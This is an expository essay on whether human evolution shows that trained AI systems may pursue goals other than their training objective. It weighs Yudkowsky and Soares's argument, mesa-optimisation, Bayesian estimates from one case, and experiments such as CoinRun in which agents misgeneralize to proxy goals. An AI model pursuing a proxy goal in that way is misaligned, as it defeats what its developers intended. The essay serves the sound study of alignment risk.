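# What human evolution can show about the goals of trained AI: possibility, likelihood or mechanism

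## The argument from human evolution and three ways to read it

The argument from human evolution is used in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced humans, who mostly care about other things, such as good food, sex, friendship and music. Proponents infer that developers who train an AI system towards some objective should not count on the system to pursue it.

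Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the argument many times, most recently with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses "an analogy to humans and human evolution". *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, by a critic of the book, calls this analogy the book's main argument that current methods of alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) will fail.

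People draw different conclusions from human evolution about the goals of trained AI. Some conclude only that a trained system can end up with goals of its own. Others conclude that it probably will, or claim to know what causes this to happen. These claims need different premises, and an objection that refutes one may not affect another.

### The human case

Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's contribution to the spread of its genes through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) explains how to calculate it. An effect on a relative's offspring counts in proportion to relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling and one eighth for a cousin. Selection favours helping a relative when c < br, where c is the number of offspring the helper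 loses, b is the number the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. It therefore favours giving up one child to help a full sister only if she raises more than two extra children as a result. Wild and West add that selection leads organisms to look "as if" they were designed to maximise inclusive fitness. This leaves open whether an organism wants anything and, if so, what it wants.

Tooby and Cosmides (2015), two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, disagreed with fellow Darwinians who explained human behaviour as a striving for reproduction. In their account, selection favoured the brain designs that most increased fitness under ancestral conditions, and people today run those designs whether or not they still increase fitness: "Organisms are adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers." They point out that many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception,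 while sperm banks, which offer a high probability of offspring, have to pay men to contribute. They add that in a range of wealthy nations, the people who could afford more children choose to have fewer.

Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how human desires evolved. An ancestral animal could not work out that eating sugary food in autumn would give it the fat to survive winter and mate in spring. Its genes instead built a brain that found sugar rewarding, so the animal only had to learn where the sugar was. When human ancestors later became able to reason about almost anything, they used that ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. They could not have aimed at inclusive genetic fitness itself, because nobody had the concept before the twentieth century.

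In this account, sweetness and sexual pleasure are proxies. A proxy is something that went along with a high score during selection or training and that the resulting system pursues for its own sake. As long as sweet things carried calories and sex led to babies, an observer could hardly have told a creature that wanted the proxies from one that wanted fitness. Two modern inventions now make it possible to have sweetness without the calories and sex without the babies.

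One example is contraception. The human brain delivers pleasure from sex whether or not the sex can lead to conception, and people have no instinctive revulsion against condoms. The other is sucralose, an artificial sweetener. *Low Calorie Sweeteners Differ in Their Physiological Effects in Humans* credits the sweet taste receptor with detecting carbohydrates that may serve as a source of energy. *Sweet Taste Adaptation to Sugars, Sucralose, and Their Blends* reports that sucralose binds to the same pocket of that receptor as table sugar and is about 600 times sweeter. Yet the body does not metabolise most of the sucralose a person swallows, which is why *Chiral Alkyl Halides* classes it as noncaloric.

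Contraception is a stronger example than sucralose. A couple who use contraception throughout their lives have fewer children than they might have had, so acting on what they want rather than what selection favoured lowers their fitness. Sucralose shows that people like sweetness apart from calories, but it shows little about lost fitness, because a dieter who puts it in coffee may have just as many children as before.

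Yudkowsky and Soares put both into a story, which *IABIED Book Review*, a long review of their book, retells. Two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects them to care about fitness alone, and so to eat only for nourishment and have sex only for offspring. The other expects a collection of drives that merely correlated with fitness, which humans will go on following even after they understand what fitness is. In the story the second alien is right. The name for what that alien foresaw is goal divergence, the condition in which a system pursues something other than the measure it was selected or trained on. (Some critics doubt that humans have diverged at all, or as far as the story suggests.)

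### From selection to training

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large collection of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Developers set them by gradient descent. The procedure runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network did. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and starts again with new examples. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size:

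θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L is the list of all the slopes. In reinforcement learning the measure is a reward, which the procedure is designed to raise. "Training objective" covers both loss and reward. Gradient descent keeps whatever adjustments improve the score, and no programmer writes a goal into the parameters.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how this resembles evolution. It separates what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for something that would, but the cap itself does no searching. Many neural networks may be like this, and so are plants, which carry out responses that selection has fixed in advance. However, a network could contain its own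 search, which compares possible plans and picks those that score well by some internal standard. There would then be two optimisers, whose objectives could differ. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimiser and the searching network the mesa-optimiser.

"Outer optimiser" is a plainer and somewhat wider term for the first of these. It means a process, such as natural selection or gradient descent, that selects or adjusts systems by how well they score on some measure. The argument from human evolution needs natural selection to correspond to gradient descent, inclusive genetic fitness to the training objective, and human wants to the goals of the trained AI. It also needs the ancestral environment to correspond to the situations the AI met in training, and the modern world, with its condoms and sweeteners, to the situations it meets afterwards. A distribution shift is a change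 between the situations a system was trained in and those it later meets.

A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why the shift matters. Developers train an agent to get through mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from the training results which goal the agent has learned. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the first goal heads for the door, while an agent with the second walks just as competently to a red object. Redness in the training mazes corresponds to sweetness on the savannah. Once training has ended, the training objective no longer directly affects what the agent does, since only the finished network produces the actions.

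The correspondence is loose in at least one place. Selection changes genomes from one generation to the next, but a person's wants also depend on within-lifetime learning. The mapping above treats the brain as the finished product of the outer optimiser and gives that learning no counterpart. Several critics of the argument start from this gap. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as "an evocative analogy" and "to some extent, an existence proof".

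### Item 16 of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky claims much more for the argument from human evolution. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) will kill everyone. Item 16 in MIRI's copy of the list states the argument in four sentences.

In the opening sentence, Yudkowsky says he wants to establish that training hard on an exact loss function does not thereby create an explicit representation of that function inside the AI that the AI keeps pursuing under distribution shift. Because he is denying a combination of conditions, his claim can be true in more than one way. An AI might have no representation of the loss. It might also represent the loss accurately but pursue something else, roughly as a biology student can define inclusive fitness without planning to have children.

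The second sentence starts with a fact about people, that they "don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". The part after the semicolon is a general statement, based on this one species, that outer optimisation even on a very exact and very simple loss function "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". Inclusive fitness may not be such an exact and simple loss function. Wild and West wrote their paper to defend it against Fromhage and colleagues, who hold that organisms appear designed to maximise a different quantity, and Yudkowsky himself calls the concept highly abstract in *Thou Art Godshatter*. The process itself, in which some genes leave more copies than others, is simple.

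The third sentence has to carry the reader from the species to the rule, and it contains three separate supports.

Yudkowsky begins with "This happens in practice in real life". Taken alone, this means that goal divergence has happened at least once, so outer optimisers can produce it.

He goes on to say that divergence "is what happened in the only case we know about", which means one case out of one. He makes clearer what he is counting in item 15, where he complains of readers who give weight to other observations and little to "our one data point actually featuring the phenomenon in question". The phenomenon is an outer optimiser producing a general intelligence, which excludes plants and networks that sort photographs.

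Finally, he writes that there are "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again". His reason is that when an outer optimiser searches with limited resources, the first solutions it finds that do fairly well on its measure are not systems that have the measure as their goal. In item 21 he adds that we should expect the same dynamic from natural selection and gradient descent. He calls its central result "Capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that skills carry over to new situations but the intended goals do not.

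The last sentence of item 16 is more modest than the rest of the list. In it, Yudkowsky says the preceding argument is enough to refute alignment proposals that assume heavy training on a concept yields *perfect* pursuit of it. In the 2025 book, he and Soares hold that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Human evolution is the evidence for both conclusions, but the second is much stronger.

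### Three readings

Each support in the third sentence gives a different reading of the argument. On the possibility reading, human evolution shows that an outer optimiser can produce goal divergence. On the likelihood reading, it is a data point about how often outer optimisers do so. This reading relies on a reference class, the set of cases used to calculate the frequency. On the mechanism reading, human evolution illustrates or confirms a general cause of goal divergence that also operates in AI training.

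| Reading | Conclusion | Premises it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | An outer optimiser can produce a system that pursues something other than the optimiser's measure. | Natural selection is an outer optimiser with fitness as its measure. Humans pursue something else. | A demonstration that humans do pursue fitness in the relevant sense, or that natural selection has no measure in the relevant sense. |
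| Likelihood | Outer optimisers produce goal divergence more often than one would have thought without the human case, so it is also more probable in AI. | Both premises above. Humans and the AI systems at issue belong to one reference class. The human case is a fair draw from that class. | A better reference class in which most systems pursue their measure, or a demonstration that people would have cited a diverging case whatever the true frequency. |
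| Mechanism | The cause that made humans diverge also operates in AI training and tends to make AI systems diverge. | Someone can state the cause. It accounts for the human divergence. AI training meets the conditions under which it works. | Evidence that humans diverged for a reason peculiar to genetic selection, or trained systems that meet the conditions and do not diverge. |

The likelihood reading doesn't require a theory of why divergence happens, just as an insurer can price the risk of house fires from past claims without knowing how each fire started. The mechanism reading can rest on a single case. An engineer who learns from one wreck that a certain steel turns brittle in cold water can warn the owners of every ship built from it, provided the diagnosis is right.

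Critics of the argument often do not say which reading they have in mind. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is less like raw natural selection than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. If that is right, it bears on whether humans and AI systems belong in the same reference class and whether a cause that operates in one also operates in the other, but not on whether divergence happened in humans. Hubinger and colleagues' "existence proof" committed them to little more than the possibility reading.

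### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

To compare the readings one needs a way to express how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. Bayes' rule provides it. For a hypothesis H and an observation E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In that form the rule reads:

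odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a mechanic knows that 20% of the cars of a certain model that she sees have a loose heat shield. Of the cars with a loose shield, 90% rattle. Of the others, 30% rattle. One of these cars comes in rattling. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds of a loose shield rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 cars, 18 of the 20 with a loose shield rattle, and so do 24 of the other 80, so 18 of the 42 rattling cars, or about 43%, have a loose shield.

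The rattle more than doubled the probability of a loose shield but still left it below 50%, because most cars arrive without a loose shield. If 60% of the cars had come in with loose shields, the same rattle would have raised the mechanic's estimate from 60% to about 82%. If 90% of the cars without loose shields also rattled, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and she would learn nothing from the noise.

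For the human case, E is the observation that humans diverged from inclusive genetic fitness. H might be the hypothesis that gradient descent will usually give capable AI systems goals other than their training objective. The top of the fraction is the probability that humans would have diverged if H is true, and the bottom is the probability that they would have diverged if H is false. The mechanic could take her two percentages from the garage's records, but nobody has such records for outer optimisers that produce general intelligence. Both probabilities therefore have to come from an argument about how evolution and gradient descent are related.

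## Possibility: what a single counterexample proves

The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one failure refutes the claim that the expression always gives a prime, however many successes came before it. It isn't enough to work out how often the expression fails, and at n = 42 the result is prime again.

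An existence proof shows that something can happen by producing one instance of it. On the possibility reading, humans are that instance, and they are supposed to refute the claim that optimising hard on an exact measure always yields a system that pursues that measure. Yudkowsky attributes this claim to his opponents in item 16 of the list on MIRI's site.

A counterexample has to be genuine. If 1,681 were prime, it would not disprove the rule that n² + n + 41 is always prime. In the human case, critics dispute both that fitness is the measure natural selection uses and that humans pursue something other than fitness.

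### Whether humans are a genuine case

The simplest objection is that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so humans cannot have departed from them. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical post from January 2026, raises this objection, then repairs the argument by replacing "goal" with "loss function". The repair works because gradient descent doesn't want a low loss either, and the argument only needs a process that keeps some things and discards others according to a measure. Soares agrees, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, that evolution is not the sort of entity that can want anything. This doesn't reassure him, because an AI might likewise decide that human wishes were too incoherent to count as clear goals.

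AI training still differs from natural selection in that developers write down a loss function beforehand, and anyone can look it up. Biologists have to infer the measure for natural selection from what spreads, which leaves room to argue about what it is.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that selection acts on whatever traits happen to be useful at the time, and that fitness only measures how strongly it acts. Most peppered moths in England used to be pale, which hid them from birds. When factory soot blackened the cities, selection favoured dark moths, and they became more common. When the air cleared, it favoured pale moths, which took over again.

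Sotala also works through a case in which a breeder wants pale moths. Suppose a single gene controls colour and comes in a pale version and a dark version. Each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. If each of these moths contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the counts are:

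pale: 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400, so fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600, so fitness is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The pale version has higher fitness, and its share rises from 60% to 67.5%. But the breeder was selecting for paleness. It would be odd to say that he was selecting for fitness and this happened to favour pale moths. Sotala thinks the same description applies when birds do the selecting, because the equations are the same.

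If so, we should ask whether humans still want the particular things that selection favoured. Sotala answers that they mostly do. Selection favoured caring about one's children, for example, and people still do. He cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. He also denies that contraception was a break with the past, since parents have always had ways to limit their families. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one field study ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that human evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI would keep the goals its developers selected for.

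A reader who replied to Sotala accepted most of the biology but pointed out that cause and effect run in different directions in the two moth cases. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In a sooty city, the surroundings determine which moths survive and breed, and the population's colour follows from that. When the soot cleared, a different colour was favoured, but still because moths of that colour left more descendants. The reader compared this with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. Early in training, a tactic may work against weak opponents, then stop working once opponents learn to defend against it, but the measure of success is winning throughout.

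Sotala answered that AlphaGo at least gets its reward for winning throughout, whereas selection can reverse completely. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote. The toxin helps while rivals have no defence, but once all the survivors are immune it only wastes energy, and selection then favours bacteria that don't make it. To Sotala this resembles rewarding AlphaGo for winning and then for losing. But the reader's description seems to fit better, because in both phases the bacteria that spread are the ones that leave more descendants, so making the toxin is like a tactic.

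The infanticide figures don't support the objection either. A forager mother who can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by giving up a newborn, in which case the practice served fitness. In other cases parents may have put their own welfare first, which would mean humans were pursuing goals other than fitness long before condoms. The figures are evidence against the claim that people consistently served fitness until modern technology arrived, but the possibility reading doesn't depend on when the divergence began.

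In this exchange, Sotala separated two claims that he thought people often confuse. The first is that a behaviour created by selection continues even when it no longer has the consequences that selection favoured, so an AI trained towards some goal may not keep to it in a very different setting. He wrote that he had no objections to this claim. The second is that humans now do things completely unrelated to what selection favoured, and that this gives strong reason to expect the same of AI. His essay is best read as an attack on this second claim, which he rejects.

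*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the measure in another way. The post partly replies to *A lot of people want kids*, a page Yudkowsky and Soares published alongside their book. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect parents would be delighted for their children to have it, which would show that people care about children rather than genes.

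The critic replies that Yudkowsky and Soares use "gene" to mean a stretch of DNA, when the relevant meaning is a unit of heredity, the thing that makes offspring resemble their parents. If selection favoured larger numbers of DNA molecules, animals would pack spare copies of their genome into every cell, which would use almost no extra resources. Animals don't do this, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. The critic argues that selection favours the spread of inherited traits, so a child without DNA who took after her parents would count as a success. Most people want a future full of people like themselves, so the critic considers humans "somewhat" aligned with selection.

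This is a good objection to the thought experiment, and the question may not even have an answer. A reader of Katja Grace's essay *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* observed that all the genes selection favoured in animals were made of DNA. The historical record therefore fits "spread DNA" and "spread heritable traits" equally well, just as the training mazes in the example from Hubinger and colleagues fitted both "reach the door" and "reach something red".

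The rest of the human case doesn't depend on what genes are made of. A sperm donor's children inherit his traits as well as his DNA, yet sperm banks still have to pay donors. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* praised its point about genes but noted that the number of babies people have is easy to measure, and is far above chance and far below the maximum.

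The critic replies that selection could have made people much more obsessed with babies but did not, presumably because such people would have done worse at other things, such as keeping a community going. The drives that seem to depart from fitness may be the ones that led to industry and a vastly larger population. The critic admits that this is speculative. Even if it is true, it explains why selection produced creatures that pursue proxies, and it gives no reason to think that they pursue fitness.

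In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell bases his case mainly on population, which he treats as the score, and he holds that only the score matters. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000, and he calls this a triumph of alignment. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, and they have not.

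His critics reply that natural selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. One of them describes a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Suppose that 500 carriers leave 495 offspring and 500 non-carriers leave 450. The population shrinks from 1,000 to 945, but the carriers' share grows from 50% to 52%. The gene will keep spreading even if it drives the species to extinction. Sotala's essay gives an example from a textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take over. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, spend their energy on wood and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

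Cannell answered that selection also works on larger groups, and that genomes contain defences against genes that spread at the expense of their carriers. His opponent thought this form of selection was far too weak to matter here, and accused him of choosing the measure after seeing the result. Any search would count as a success if its most extreme outcome could be declared its goal afterwards.

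Grace's version of the argument is open to a similar objection. She suggests that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humanity may be very good at surviving. But survival is useful for almost any purpose. A species that cared only about music would also want to survive, so humanity's survival is weak evidence that people pursue survival for its own sake.

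A simpler reason Cannell's argument doesn't affect the possibility reading is that it concerns how well a system scores, while goal divergence concerns what the system pursues. An agent that pursues red things scores perfectly in a maze where all the doors are red. Cannell himself says that evolution didn't make humans optimise mentally for fitness, because that would probably have been a poor design. His argument may show that this divergence has done little harm to human fitness so far, but it doesn't settle whether divergence in an AI would do harm.

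Humans are a counterexample to the universal claim that Yudkowsky's opponents are supposed to hold, that a trained system perfectly pursues the measure it was optimised for. Someone who wants two children, a career and a house by the sea is not perfectly pursuing inclusive fitness on any definition. Humans are a much weaker counterexample to the more modest claim that hard optimisation always yields a system that cares about the measure *to some extent*. Many people want children for their own sake, and if the measure is the spread of heritable traits, wanting children is close to caring about it.

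### From natural selection to gradient descent

The human case shows that *some* outer optimiser can produce goal divergence, but not that gradient descent on neural networks can. Someone could give up the universal claim about outer optimisers and still hold that gradient descent always yields a network that pursues its training objective.

Someone might retreat to this position because evolution and AI training work differently. As *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, selection produces a genome, and each person's brain then develops from it, whereas AI training adjusts the AI itself. The critic thinks no genome could reliably specify an adult who wants something as abstract as fitness. If so, humans came to want other things because of a limit that doesn't apply to gradient descent. A counterexample to the narrower claim would have to be a trained network.

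*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that simply acts incompetently in the new situation doesn't count. The paper describes its results as the first empirical demonstrations of the problem, and traces public discussion of the evolution analogy in this context back to at least 2016.

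Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A program generates endless levels, and in each one the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. It still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

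An agent that ignores coins will sometimes bump into one, so success rates alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of training, then tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

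Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. "Go right" and "go to the wall" fit its behaviour equally well, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. So the part that chooses actions had learned to go right, the part that predicts reward had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to pursue the coin.

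The closest parallel to human evolution is another of their games, in which the agent is rewarded only for opening chests and needs keys to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Keys had helped the agent earn reward, much as sweet food helped human ancestors reproduce, and the agent came across keys more often than the reward itself.

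The narrower claim might still hold if the training levels are to blame. When the coin is always on the right, the reward doesn't distinguish between going for the coin and going to the right-hand side. Perhaps gradient descent always yields the intended goal once training is varied enough to separate the two. The CoinRun results give this some support. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a separate replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent find coins anywhere.

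Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. These agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Gradient descent can therefore leave a proxy in place even when it sometimes fails during training.

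The CoinRun agent refutes the narrower claim, that training yields a system that pursues the training objective, whether the agent has the wrong goal or no goal at all. A sceptic might say that it has none and that "move right" is a habit. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for this, which compares how probable an agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable it is if it is following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent which walked neatly to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. But the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent's behaviour. They also don't claim to have shown a network that runs its own search for plans.

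The CoinRun agents were trained by gradient descent, but they were small networks playing simple games, not general intelligences. Humans are general intelligences, but gradient descent did not produce them. Neither case by itself rules out a claim only about general intelligences trained by gradient descent. For those systems, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* recommends looking at direct evidence from current models instead of any analogy.

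### How far the counterexample moves an estimate

Take someone who gives the universal claim a probability of 20%. If it is true, an AI trained on a good objective will pursue that objective, and there is no risk from goal divergence. If it is false, let the risk of a misaligned AI be r. The overall estimate is then

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × r = 0.8r

If the universal claim were true, a genuine counterexample could not exist. The numerator of the likelihood ratio for that claim is therefore zero, which makes the posterior odds zero whatever the prior odds were. The 20% credence in the claim falls to zero, and the estimate rises from 0.8r to r. Someone who gave the claim no credence already had an estimate of r, so theirs doesn't change.

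With r set at 10% for illustration, the effect depends entirely on where a person starts:

| Probability given to the universal claim | Estimated risk before the counterexample | Estimated risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

Everyone ends up at r, and the counterexample doesn't affect how large r is. Only the likelihood and mechanism readings could give a reason to raise r.

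The calculation assumes that the counterexample is genuine. Someone who has followed the disputes over moths and molecules might be only 95% sure that humans are a counterexample. The universal claim can be true only if they are not, so its probability is at most 5%, and the estimate is at least 0.95r.

It also matters which universal claim the 20% applied to. If it was the narrower one about gradient descent, the CoinRun agents are a counterexample but humans are not. In that case, human evolution adds nothing for a person who already knows about those agents.

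Few critics of the argument seem to have held either claim. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that a selection process can produce a system with goals other than satisfying the selection criterion as well as possible ("I do not have any objection to this weak form"), as does the philosopher William MacAskill. A critic who already gave the universal claim no credence is in the top row of the table, where the estimate doesn't change.

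## Likelihood: estimating a frequency from one case

The likelihood reading uses the human case to estimate how often goal divergence happens. Assume for now that human evolution is an instance of goal divergence and a fair draw from the class of outer optimisers that have produced general intelligence. Let p be the share of that class in which the resulting system's goals diverge. A developer about to add a new member to the class would like to know p, but has only one observation from which to estimate it.

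### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Under his rule of succession, if something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For one divergence in one trial, the probability is 2/3.

The rule assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Imagine choosing p by throwing a dart at a line that runs from 0 to 1. To run a trial, throw another dart at the line and count a divergence if it lands to the left of p, which it does with probability p. Two trials therefore take three darts: one for p, one for the first trial (x) and one for the second (y). The darts can land in six orders from left to right, all equally likely. Since the first trial gave a divergence, x must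 be to the left of p, which leaves three orders:

x, y, p

y, x, p

x, p, y

In two of the three, y is to the left of p as well, so the second trial gives a divergence with probability 2/3.

Someone who doesn't think all values of p equally likely can use a more flexible prior, the Beta distribution. It has two settings, a and b, and gives each value of p a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

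The average value of p is then a/(a + b), which is the person's estimate that the next case will diverge. By Bayes' rule, seeing one divergence multiplies the weight on each value of p by p itself. This turns a into a + 1 and leaves b alone, so the new estimate is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

The settings work like counts of imaginary past cases, a with divergence and b without. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which uses the same family of priors to forecast when AGI will arrive, calls the imaginary positive cases "virtual successes". Laplace's rule assumes one imaginary case of each kind.

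| Prior | Estimate before the human case | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2/3, or 67% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 3/4, or 75% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 2/11, or 18% |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 3/11, or 27% |

The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for people who want to assume as little as possible, gives extra weight to values of p near 0 and 1. The other two non-uniform priors represent the view of people who expected divergence to be fairly uncommon.

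After the same observation, the estimates in the table still range from 18% to 75%. The largest shift is 25 percentage points, less than half the remaining gap between the lowest and highest estimates, so the figure of 2/3 mostly reflects the choice of prior. The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks. Before any evidence, it gives only a 1% probability to the view that fewer than one outer optimiser in a hundred produces divergence. People who think training normally works as intended would reject that starting point.

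### A bound that needs no prior

Statisticians who distrust priors can compute a confidence bound instead. They reject any value of p that would have given the observation a probability below some threshold, often 5% by convention. If p were 3%, for example, a single draw would diverge only 3% of the time, so they reject 3%. They keep values of 5% or more, so the 95% lower confidence bound from one divergence in one trial is 5%.

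That is a very weak constraint. Anywhere from none to 94% of the outer optimisers in the class could produce systems that pursue their measure. Five divergences in five trials would raise the bound to 55%, but it would take 29 in a row to raise it above 90%.

The uniform prior gives a higher figure. After one divergence, the probability that p is below v is v², so there is a 5% chance that p is below 22%. Both calculations use the same single case, so the difference between 22% and the earlier 5% comes from the prior.

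### What one case can still do

One case can still count heavily against some hypotheses. Suppose divergence is either very rare (p = 1%), common (p = 50%) or nearly certain (p = 99%). The human case favours "common" over "very rare" by a likelihood ratio of 50, and "nearly certain" over "common" by a ratio of about 2. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three would end up with less than 1% on "very rare", 33% on "common" and 66% on "nearly certain".

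So the human case should matter most to a person who took seriously the idea that divergence almost never happens, and how much it matters depends on what else that person thought possible. Take two people who both start with an estimate of 10%. One holds the Beta(1, 9) prior from the table, which spreads its weight smoothly over low values of p, and moves to 18%. The other is 90% sure that p is 1% but gives a 10% probability to its being 91%. The average is also 10%:

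0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

After taking the human case into account, the second person gives the high value a probability of 0.091/0.1, or 91%, and their estimate rises to 83%. In general, the estimate rises by the variance of the prior (a measure of its spread) divided by the prior's average, and the second person's prior is far more spread out than the first's.

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, the astronomer Kipping (2020) describes an extreme prior, named after Haldane, that puts almost all its weight on 0 and 1. The idea is that life probably arises on either nearly all suitable planets or very few, because the laws of nature are unlikely to be tuned so that it arises on about half. In the Beta formula the Haldane prior has a = 0 and b = 0, so a single positive case would raise the estimate to 100%. However, its weights do not add up to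 a finite total, even after the observation, and Kipping preferred the milder Jeffreys prior.

The same reasoning could apply to outer optimisers. Perhaps some general cause makes nearly all of them produce divergence, or no such cause exists and few of them do. The human case would then be strong evidence, but mostly because of the belief that p is close to 0 or 1, and that belief needs its own justification.

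A single draw can also mislead someone who does the calculation correctly. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a woman who has spent her life in a prison cell. She knows that she was born in Wales and that the United States exists, but she doesn't know the population of either. If she starts with a uniform prior on the Welsh share of the two populations combined, her own birth should raise her probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4. A prisoner born in Monaco, where only about four in every million people are born, could reason the same way about Monaco. Both would be wrong without having made a statistical mistake. Brewer and colleagues point out that an unlucky sample can mislead any statistical method, and with a sample of one there are no other data to correct the error.

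### Life's early start on Earth

Researchers who study life in the universe have worked on this kind of problem for decades. They know of only one planet where life arose, Earth, and want to know how often life arises on similar planets.

Researchers disagree about whether the existence of life on Earth is evidence about how easily life arises. Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it is not, because people were bound to find themselves on a planet with life whether life arises easily or hardly ever. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, replies that one should use the probabilities as they stood before life began. Similarly, ten heads in a row are evidence that a coin has two heads, even though the tosses have already happened.

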